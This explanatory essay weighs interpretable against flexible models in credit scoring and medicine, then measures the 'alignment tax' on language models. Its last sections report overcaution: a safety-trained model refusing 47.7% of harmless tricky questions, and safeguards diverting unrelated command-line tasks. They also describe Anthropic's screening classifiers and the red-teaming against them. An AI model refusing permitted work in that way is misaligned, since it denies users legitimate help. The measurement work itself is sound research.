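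Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, instead choose the whole numbers that lead to the best decisions. Their method maximises net benefit, the measure used earlier to compare treatment decisions, across several risk thresholds. One of their scores for Give Me Some Credit has five lines:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
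| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 1 for every 10% |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Any previous late payment | +9 |

A 40-year-old who uses 60% of her credit limits, has nine open accounts and no real estate loan, and has paid late once gets 6 + 1 + 9 = 16 points. The score's second table converts 15 to 17 points into a 26.8% risk of serious delinquency. Without the late payment, she would have 7 points and a 2.8% risk.

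In a separate test on the same file, a four-input version had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.839 for XGBoost, 0.842 for logistic regression and 0.814 for RiskSLIM. But Chi and Birbil had simplified the data for every model, for example by merging three counts of late payments into a single yes-or-no input, which left XGBoost with fewer patterns to find. Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard had an AUC of 0.850 on a different split of the same file. Chi and Birbil's test therefore probably understates how much accuracy the four-input version loses.

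The losses were larger on eight other public data sets, which cover subjects from heart disease to spam. Compared with XGBoost, the average loss was 1.7 points for the net-benefit score, 3.0 points for RiskSLIM and 0.5 points for ordinary logistic regression. More than half of RiskSLIM's loss came from one small data set, on which it selected no inputs. The net-benefit score's largest loss was 7.3 points, on a data set of 303 heart patients.

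Chi and Birbil stopped each search after ten minutes, and on several data sets the software had not proved that it had found the best score. A longer search might reduce the loss. The net-benefit scores' predicted risks were also significantly better calibrated than XGBoost's, an advantage that AUC does not measure.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds short scores from boosted trees with one split each. If the split "aged 60 or over" appears in three trees that add 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the method merges them into one line worth 0.4 points. The points are decimals, but people can still add them up by hand.

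| Prediction | Logistic regression (AUC) | Boosted risk score (AUC) | XGBoost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in UK Biobank, a large health study | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Heart disease | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Home-equity credit risk | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.801 |

The boosted score was 1.4 points behind XGBoost on average, though Georgantas and Richiardi tuned XGBoost and kept the same few settings for their own method throughout. Logistic regression was 0.9 points behind XGBoost and beat the boosted score on three of the four tasks. As with the whole-number scores, much of the loss comes from making the model short enough to use by hand, which is unnecessary for a lender that runs its scorecard on a computer.

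### Logistic regression with help from trees

Other researchers start with logistic regression and use trees to capture what it misses. Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR) grows trees with one or two splits and turns their branches into yes-or-no inputs. For the rural lender, one input could be "steady wages and flexible dates". A logistic regression then weights each input, and a penalty removes the weak ones. The result is still a list of weighted conditions, though it can be long. When Schwartz and colleagues tried PLTR on Lending Club loans, it predicted less accurately than both XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine.

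Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, keep the two parts separate. They fit a scorecard, train XGBoost to predict its errors, and combine the two:

hybrid prediction = scorecard prediction + weight × predicted error

The weight is largest when the scorecard's prediction is close to 50%, where it is least certain.

| Data | Scorecard (AUC) | Hybrid (AUC) | XGBoost (AUC) |
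|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards, default | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| East African household survey, owning a bank account | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.873 |

The hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data and lost 0.4 points on the survey, within the margin of error. But it did so largely by relying on XGBoost itself. To measure how much, Kanziga and colleagues divide the scorecard's prediction by the sum of that prediction and the size of the correction. If the scorecard predicts 30% and the trees add 10 points, the ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. They count a prediction as fully interpretable if the ratio is at least 0.9, and as driven by machine learning if it is below 0.7. Only about 6% of cases in each data set were fully interpretable, while 65% of the Taiwanese cases and 59% of the survey cases were driven by machine learning.

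The ratio is a rough guide because its formula makes low predictions look less interpretable. The same 10-point correction gives a ratio of 0.90 when the scorecard predicts 90% and 0.67 when it predicts 20%. In the survey, people with only primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than others to fall into the machine learning group. The formula may explain part of that difference if the scorecard gives these people a lower chance of owning an account.

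The Taiwanese result also suggests that binning does not always close the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees, since this scorecard used bins and weights of evidence and was still 5.6 points behind XGBoost. Koklev's constraints reduced AUC by 0.8% to 1.2% on the same data, which would be 0.6 to 0.9 points here. A lender that only needed the direction of certain effects to be right could therefore keep most of XGBoost's lead.

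### Scorecards trained to copy a tree ensemble

A lender can also use a flexible model to train a scorecard and then deploy only the scorecard. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes this approach for a portfolio of home-equity loans with a default rate of only 0.2%. At that rate, a bin of 2,000 borrowers would contain about four defaulters, and a chance difference of one or two would considerably change the points assigned to that bin. As a result, FICO's usual method produced weak scorecards.

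FICO first trained an ensemble of many shallow trees, each on part of the data and a few inputs. The ensemble outperformed the scorecard. FICO then built separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers and set the points in each bin to match the ensemble's scores instead of the few recorded defaults. Every borrower in a bin has a score from the ensemble, so the average is much steadier than a count of four defaulters.

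FICO calls the final scorecards "almost as predictive" as the ensemble, which is too vague to compare with the losses above. The method helps only when the flexible model has found something the scorecard missed. In the 2026 benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, boosted trees did no better than logistic regression when defaults were that rare. FICO may have had more defaulters in total, and its scorecards, unlike the benchmark's logistic regression, needed enough of them in every bin.

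### What remains hidden in a constrained ensemble

A copied scorecard is as readable as any other scorecard, but boosted trees with monotonic constraints are still a large collection of trees. The lender knows from the constraint that another late payment cannot lower an applicant's predicted risk, but not how much it adds or how that amount depends on her income and debts. To give her adverse action reasons, the lender still has to calculate each input's contribution, which depends on the comparison group. The constraint does ensure that having too few late payments is never one of those reasons.

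Constraints also address only problems that somebody has anticipated. The pneumonia researchers could have required a boosted model never to treat asthma as protective, because they had already seen that problem in a readable rule. They had no such warning about chest pain, and discovered that problem only by looking at the model's graphs.

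## What lenders and hospitals have adopted

If flexible models are much more accurate than readable ones, the lenders and hospitals free to use them should have switched by now. Some have. The online lender Upstart has used machine learning to approve loans since at least 2017, and Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, replaced its logistic regression for predicting sepsis with boosted trees in 2022. Others use models that are less accurate than they could be. One US bank with about $200 billion in assets judged personal loan applicants with a grid based on two numbers, their credit score and debt-to-income ratio. An ordinary scorecard would probably have predicted better and stayed readable, so a need for transparency does not explain the bank's choice.

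### Surveys of AI in finance

Figures for AI adoption in finance cover much more than credit models. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of UK financial firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). That figure includes firms that use AI only to summarise documents as well as those that approve loans with boosted trees. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of the uses. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) explains that the regulators added questions about generative AI to that survey. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) also describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative AI and agents.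 The rise from 58% to 75% may therefore have little to do with credit scoring.

The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists credit scoring among banks' uses of AI and gives greater accuracy as the reason. The list doesn't show how common this use is or which models banks choose. Banks' answers to surveys about AI use also depend on whether they count scorecards as AI, which the EU's AI Act leaves open.

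A survey of the adoption of flexible models would have to ask separately which type of model banks use to decide on each kind of loan and which type they use to calculate their capital. A bank may use boosted trees for loan approvals and logistic regression for capital, because only the capital model needs a supervisor's permission. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the UK regulators scheduled their next survey for 2026.

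### The scores that US mortgage agencies accept

The adoption of credit scores is easier to track, because lenders have to name the score they use. For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-controlled companies that buy US mortgages from lenders, accepted only Classic FICO, a score from the late 1990s. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), has since approved two newer scores. The dates below come from FHFA's *Credit Scores*.

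| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Congress requires a process for validating newer scores |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 |
| January 2025 | FHFA abandons the planned start in late 2025 without setting a new date |
| July 2025 | FHFA decides that lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | Some lenders start using VantageScore 4.0 |
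| September 2026 | All approved lenders may use it |

As of October 2026, lenders could not yet use FICO 10T for loans they sell to the two companies, and FHFA had not set a date for retiring Classic FICO. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, is also adopting both new scores, according to FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026).

The old and new scores differ most clearly in the data they use. Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026) explains that both new scores are based on a borrower's behaviour over 24 months instead of at a single date. Suppose two people each owe $5,000 on their credit cards today, but two years ago one owed $9,000 and the other $1,000. A score based on today's balances doesn't distinguish between them, while the new scores reflect that one is paying off debt and the other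 is running it up. FHFA says the new scores also use rent payments and predict default better.

Neither company publishes its formula. FICO kept its scorecards after testing neural networks and boosted trees on an earlier score. VantageScore attributes its score's accuracy to new data and "advanced analytics", a vague term. When it launched version 4.0 in 2017, it said it had used machine learning to help design scorecards for people with little recent credit activity. That would make version 4.0 a readable model built with help from a flexible one, like the copied scorecards in the previous section.

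The switch took eight years from the law to general availability, including four after FHFA approved the new scores as more accurate. When FHFA consulted the industry, the concerns it heard were about the timetable, coordination between agencies, and the data companies needed to test the new scores. It published past VantageScore results for tens of millions of loans in 2024, but none for FICO 10T until July 2026. Adopting a better score can evidently take years for reasons other than the model's readability.

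### Upstart and a Chinese online lender

Upstart had more freedom to change its methods than a bank tied to an old system. It uses information such as education and employment in addition to credit reports. In 2017 the CFPB gave it a no-action letter stating that the bureau's staff had no present intention of recommending action against its model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional data and no machine learning.

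The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reports that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. It approved people with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often. The bureau did not replicate these results. The results also combine the effects of better data and a more flexible method, so they do not measure what a lender gives up by using a readable model.

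*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) used records from Upstart, where Carmichael worked, to separate the effect of extra data from the effect of machine learning. It compared three models. The first was the traditional one, a logistic regression with more than 1,400 variables from credit reports. The second added education, type of job, purpose of the loan and the device the applicant used, but was still a logistic regression. The third was Upstart's own model, a random forest. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) made a similar comparison at a large Chinese online lender, where the extra data came from borrowers' phones and online shopping.

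| Lender | Logistic regression, traditional data (AUC) | Logistic regression, all data (AUC) | Lender's flexible model (AUC) | Share of gain due to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Chinese lender | 0.594 | 0.607 | 0.639 | 29% |

The flexible method raised the AUC by about 2 points at Upstart and 3 at the Chinese lender. Even the 2 points may partly reflect extra data, if Upstart's model had inputs that the second regression lacked. All the AUCs are low, partly because each lender had already used its own model to reject the riskiest applicants. That screening may also hide part of the flexible models' advantage.

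The Chinese comparison was also uneven. Both the lender's score and the full regression used the same 20 inputs, which the lender had picked from about 300 to suit its own model. The score had more training data, and its developers could draw on their experience when choosing weights. But Gambacorta and colleagues fitted and tested the regressions on the same loans, which overstates the regressions' performance.

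The score's lead over the full regression appeared mainly after credit tightened. In November 2017 China's central bank announced tighter rules on shadow banking, which cut off much of the funding for online loans. Borrowers who had relied on renewing their loans could no longer do so, and the lender's default rate rose by about 3 percentage points. Before the announcement, the score and the full regression did not differ significantly. Afterwards both lost accuracy, but the score lost less.

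Hand expected the opposite, that such a lead would fade as conditions change. As a check, Gambacorta and colleagues refitted the regressions to 10,000 customers from 2015 and 2016. Against these regressions, the score led even before the announcement, and its lead still widened afterwards. This evidence comes from one lender and one shock, but it weakens the case for keeping a simple model as protection against change.

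The score's advantage also depended on how long borrowers had held a bank account. Gambacorta and colleagues divided borrowers into ten groups by account length. All three models did better for borrowers with older accounts, but the regressions improved more, so the gap narrowed. An established bank whose applicants are mostly long-standing customers may therefore gain much less from a flexible model than an online lender whose applicants are mostly new. If so, it could make sense for banks to keep their scorecards while online lenders drop theirs.

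The published version of *Invisible Primes* complicates this explanation. At Upstart, people with short credit histories gained mainly from the extra data, while the more sophisticated method helped more where credit reports were fuller. The two studies' findings are compatible if a long relationship makes a few inputs more reliable while a full credit report gives a flexible model more inputs to combine, but neither study tested this.

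Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, analysed 1.8 million loans from a Chinese online bank to small firms. The bank's approach predicted default better than a scorecard using traditional data, but again the two approaches differed in both data and method.

### Official equations for heart disease

In medicine, the equations that guidelines recommend for predicting heart disease are still regressions, although their developers had plenty of data for flexible models.

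| Equation | Used in | People in the development data | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT (2023) | United States | 3.3 million | Heart attack, stroke and heart failure over 10 or 30 years |
| SCORE2 (2021) | Europe | About 680,000 | Heart attack, stroke and death from cardiovascular disease over 10 years |
| QRISK3 (2017) | United Kingdom | 7.9 million | Heart attack and stroke over 10 years |

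SCORE2 needs only a patient's age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and two cholesterol measurements. Its developers adjusted the predictions to the rate of disease in four groups of countries, and doctors can look up the result on a coloured chart. PREVENT adds diabetes, kidney function and the use of some medicines. QRISK3, the latest in a family of equations that began in 2007, has about 20 inputs, including ethnicity, several illnesses and how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is.

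These equations are too complex to work out in your head. In all three, the effect of some inputs depends on age, and QRISK3 also uses curves for age and body mass index. British doctors usually let their record software calculate QRISK3. The software could run boosted trees just as easily, so ease of calculation doesn't explain why QRISK3 is a regression. The reason may be that boosted trees would add little accuracy, since logistic regression tied with XGBoost when John and colleagues compared them on millions of medical records. But guideline committees also want an equation that any clinic can check and any software company can copy exactly, and they might keep a regression even if its AUC were a point or two lower.

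### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model after the first version was released in 2018, even though it predicted poorly. The model was a logistic regression, but Epic kept it proprietary. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At the alert threshold tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Out of 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 would involve sepsis. The model would flag 22 of these, miss 44, and raise false alarms in 159 other stays.

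The results differed from Epic's figures partly because the researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so an alert could come after a doctor had already suspected an infection.

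Later tests confirmed the weak performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65, with results from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals. Epic's models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported. Its model for deteriorating patients came close to the company's figure, at 0.79 against 0.80.

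In 2022, Epic replaced its sepsis model with boosted trees that each health system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Flagged patients in the table scored above a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases. The user numbers for May come from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

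| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
| Trained on local patients | No | Yes |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| Organisations using it, May 2025 | 125 | 78 |
| Organisations using it, August 2025 | More than 100 | 95 |

Version 2 did better on every measure at all four health systems. But Epic had changed the definition of sepsis and added local training as well as switching to boosted trees, so the difference does not show how much worse a readable method performs. To measure that, someone would have to train a logistic regression on the same local patients with the same definition. The test may also favour version 2 slightly, because its alerts were live during the study and an alert can lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that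 count towards a diagnosis of sepsis.

The new version still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Its high AUC depends partly on easy cases. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis.

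Almost three years after version 2 came out, more organisations were still using version 1 than version 2. Switching takes work. Mass General Brigham, for example, had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train the model on about 250,000 past visits. It then ran the model for almost six months without showing doctors the results, before considering whether to use it on patients.

### Separating the reasons for slow adoption

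An institution may keep a simple model because a flexible one would add little, because it fears breaking the law, because its systems are hard to change, or because it lacks skilled staff. The cases above support some of these explanations better than others.

A small gain is consistent with the cases of the official heart disease equations and banks that mostly serve long-standing customers, but not with that of the sepsis model, because version 2 was clearly better everywhere Wong and colleagues tested it. Hospitals may not have known this, because many install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

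Upstart was concerned enough about legal risk to seek a no-action letter from the CFPB, which required it to tell the bureau before making significant changes to its model. When Upstart wanted to add many new variables in April 2022, the bureau needed time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the arrangement instead of waiting. The company apparently valued quick changes more than legal reassurance, though a bank with other businesses to protect might have chosen differently.

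US regulators withdrew or loosened their guidance on credit models in 2025 and 2026, while the ECB kept its conditions for machine learning. This allows a better test of whether legal caution was the main obstacle to adopting flexible models. If it was, US banks should now adopt them faster than before, and faster than banks in the euro area. If they don't, the other explanations become more likely.

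The mortgage scores are the best evidence that old systems cause delay, because lenders, investors and software companies all had to prepare for the change. The effect of old systems is harder to separate from that of a staff shortage, because changing systems takes skilled staff. Mass General Brigham needed both data engineering and people who could validate the model. The $200 billion bank could surely have afforded analysts to build a scorecard, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain its two-number grid. Comparing large and small hospitals that use the same Epic software would help show how much staffing matters.

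### Why adoption does not measure the cost

Even a well-informed lender that is free to switch will do so only if:

yearly gain × years of use > cost of switching + cost of extra oversight

Suppose a flexible model would raise a lender's annual return by 0.2 percentage points, about the gap in the trade credit test described earlier. Switching costs $2.5 million and extra oversight costs $400,000 a year, so using the model for five years would cost $4.5 million. Over that time, a lender with $500 million in loans would gain $5 million and should switch, while one with $200 million would gain only $2 million and should not. A survey would then count one adopter and one non-adopter, even though keeping a readable model would lower either lender's return by the same 0.2 points.

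If the larger lender decides not to switch, an observer who knows its costs can infer that it expects to gain less than 0.18 points a year. If the smaller lender makes the same decision, the observer can infer only that it expects to gain less than 0.45 points. In practice, outsiders rarely know these costs, and a lender's expectation may be wrong.

A model's adoption can also make it look more accurate than it is. A lender might switch to boosted trees that predict no better than its scorecard, because one analyst can build them in a week. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first Epic model, from the company that already supplied their records software, although it ranked patients only modestly better than chance. Running both models on the same cases would measure the difference in accuracy, whether or not the institution then switched. Mass General Brigham could have done this during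 its silent trial.

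## Measured costs of aligning language models

Aligning a language model has sometimes improved its test scores and sometimes cut its reasoning score by up to about two thirds, depending on the model, the method and the tests. The largest losses occurred in small open models that researchers trained on narrow sets of refusals. Frontier laboratories publish little about how alignment training affects their models' abilities. Anthropic does publish how much extra computing some of the classifiers that screen its models' conversations need, and that figure fell from about 24% to about 1%.

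Most studies use a definition like the one in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026):

Alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The score comes from tests of general ability, so this is a performance cost and leaves out development work and delay.

### Prompts and human feedback, 2021 and 2022

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested one of the least resource-intensive methods, which was to put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of every input. It compared models with and without this prompt, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models much worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting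 the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every size. The format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did.

The prompt was also 4,600 words long, which took up more than half of what the models could read at once. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a model to respond without the prompt as it would have with it. People who compared the two versions preferred the one with the prompt only 53% of the time, so the training kept most of the prompt's benefit.

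OpenAI's InstructGPT used a stronger method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their rankings.
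3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second.

The contractors preferred the largest aligned model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but that model scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. OpenAI then repeated the third step with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The table shows results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each test began with a few worked examples.

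| Test | GPT-3 | After alignment | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with some arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The repair removed the loss on two tests and about three quarters of it on the other two. It was less effective without worked examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the repair raised it only to 15.2.

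The extra text also doubled the training time for the third step, so OpenAI reduced a performance cost by accepting a development cost. The development cost was still small, since training the model with the extra text took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5 to 20% for InstructGPT's development cost was higher, but it also covered researchers' time and contractors' pay.

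Anthropic's results were better for large models than for small ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested models of different sizes before and after this training. On average over seven tests, small models lost accuracy, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and stayed level when given some. The same training improved the programming scores of models that had already specialised in code. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

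Size doesn't explain everything, however. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on HellaSwag before the repair, while Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model gained. The companies used different training data and methods, which probably mattered too.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 examples. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. The examples in SafeChain have long reasoning taken from another model.

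| Stage | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points but removed only half of the harmful answers. On eight high-end processors, training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain. Safety training therefore took very little development effort but greatly reduced performance, whereas FICO's scorecards took a lot of development effort and lost little performance.

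Results varied between models. Another 32-billion-parameter model, trained by DeepSeek, lost only 1 point (two questions) on GPQA, a 198-question science test, after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the SafeChain examples did less damage because they came from a related DeepSeek model. A third model lost 8 points on the same test and became no safer.

In February, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed up this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They prompted a model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. They kept the original example wherever the rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it. The model's average reasoning score before safety training was 57.8%.

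| Safety examples | Score after training on originals | Score after training on rewrites | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |

Even the best result was 9 points below the original score. With DirectRefusal, the rewritten examples also lowered the average share of safe answers from 99.5% to 96.3%.

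Other methods change the training procedure instead of the examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, published one in November. At each step of training, they calculate the change to the model's weights that would most improve safety (s) and the change that would most improve reasoning (r). If the two conflict, meaning that s · r is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change:

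corrected s = s − (s · r ÷ r · r) × r

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8). The safety change would move the first weight in the direction that harms reasoning. The formula gives (0, 0.8), which leaves the first weight unchanged and keeps 80% of the length of the original change. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a similar projection. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected step does not harm reasoning, but real training steps are large enough for the smaller effects this approximation ignores to build up.

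General ability hardly changed in these tests. The first three rows below are averages over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and the last is from a single knowledge test, MMLU.

| Model size (parameters) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| 671 billion (MMLU only) | 86.6% | 85.3% |

One extra correct answer on a 30-question mathematics exam accounts for almost half of the smallest model's gain.

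Safety training made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless questions that look dangerous. Across three sets of these questions, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when the training data also included harmless questions of this kind. The safety scores published alongside the model's general scores match the version that refused 47.7%, so the near-zero tax in the table probably belongs to that version. These questions are deliberately tricky, and refusals in ordinary use would be much rarer. But a tax measured only on mathematics, coding and knowledge doesn't include this loss.

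*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier methods reduced the alignment tax but that a slight loss remained. The synthetic training text tested in *Alignment Pretraining* had only a marginal effect on general capabilities and required no new algorithm.

These reasoning results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, except for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier in January 2025, but its before-and-after comparison of general ability covers only MMLU, not mathematics or coding. Huang and colleagues also simplified the training process by training for reasoning first and safety second, whereas DeepSeek said it kept improving R1's reasoning during the stage that made it more helpful and harmless. The 31-point loss shows how much a crude method can harm a small model,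 but it is poor evidence of how much a frontier laboratory's models lose.

### Whether the tax depends on width, data and architecture

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that the alignment tax is a matter of design. He compared 63 models from 16 families on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. For each family, he calculated:

coupling = change in TruthfulQA score ÷ change in HellaSwag score

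between one model size and the next. A negative coupling means that truthfulness falls as the other ability rises. In most families the coupling was negative for small models and positive for large ones. The switch came at 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another, and two families trained on carefully selected data had no negative phase. Amin concludes that wider networks, better data and different architectures can remove the tax.

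But all 63 were base models, which had not yet been aligned. Amin measured how two test scores move together as models grow, rather than what a model loses when it is aligned. A negative coupling is also partly a product of the test because, as Askell and colleagues note, TruthfulQA's developers designed it so that larger models would do worse.

The evidence on width is the weakest. Amin divided both scores by the width of the network, and the negative relationship became positive in all five families he tested. He acknowledges that the division can create a spurious positive correlation. Suppose one model scores 40 on HellaSwag and 45 on TruthfulQA, and a model twice as wide scores 60 and 40. Dividing by widths of 1 and 2 leaves the first model's scores unchanged and reduces the second's to 30 and 20, so the wider model now scores lower on both. To support his finding, Amin also measured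 the networks' output layers separately.

His best evidence on data comes from comparing two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and he accepts that other parts of the training also changed. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to align models that differ only in width or only in data, and measure each model before and after alignment.

### Safeguard classifiers at Anthropic

Laboratories also use separate models, called classifiers, to screen conversations and block dangerous exchanges. This requires extra computing and makes the system refuse some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version, aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. When Anthropic introduced that version, it said the increase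 in refusals was not statistically significant.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the cost of each step towards the second version. In the table, their version of the earlier system is set at 100, and the other values are calculated from the ratios they report.

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 |
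| One classifier that reads both together | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one only if needed | 28 |
| Final system, with a probe inside the model | Under 4 |

The first change improved protection but made the system use more compute. In the third system, a classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the strong one screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the strong one. Newer classifier models and faster software also helped a great deal. The final system replaces the screening classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the language model has already calculated while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no compute.

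Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1%, consistent with the table, since 4% of 23.7% is about 0.9%. The new system flagged 500 in a million harmless queries (0.05%), down from 3,800. These two figures come from different periods and different models' traffic, so the new classifiers may not account for the whole drop. The final system also did better in testing, so Anthropic did not reduce overhead and refusals by accepting weaker protection.

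These figures exclude development work. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the final system, about twice the time FICO's analysts took to build their scorecards. Like FICO, Anthropic can spread its development work over many uses.

Later models show a larger cost for some users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Comparing them therefore isolates the cost of the stricter safeguards, much as Koklev's experiment did for monotonic constraints.

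The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. By paddo's account, Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity and switched them to a weaker model. If the score is the percentage of tasks completed, the safeguards must have diverted at least 5 tasks in 100, and more if the weaker model completed some of them.

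That is about a hundred times the 0.05% rate on ordinary traffic. The comparison is rough because the safeguards cover different dangers, but they evidently burden programmers more than the average user. Credit scoring had a similar pattern, with a small average gap and a much larger one for applicants with recent payment problems.

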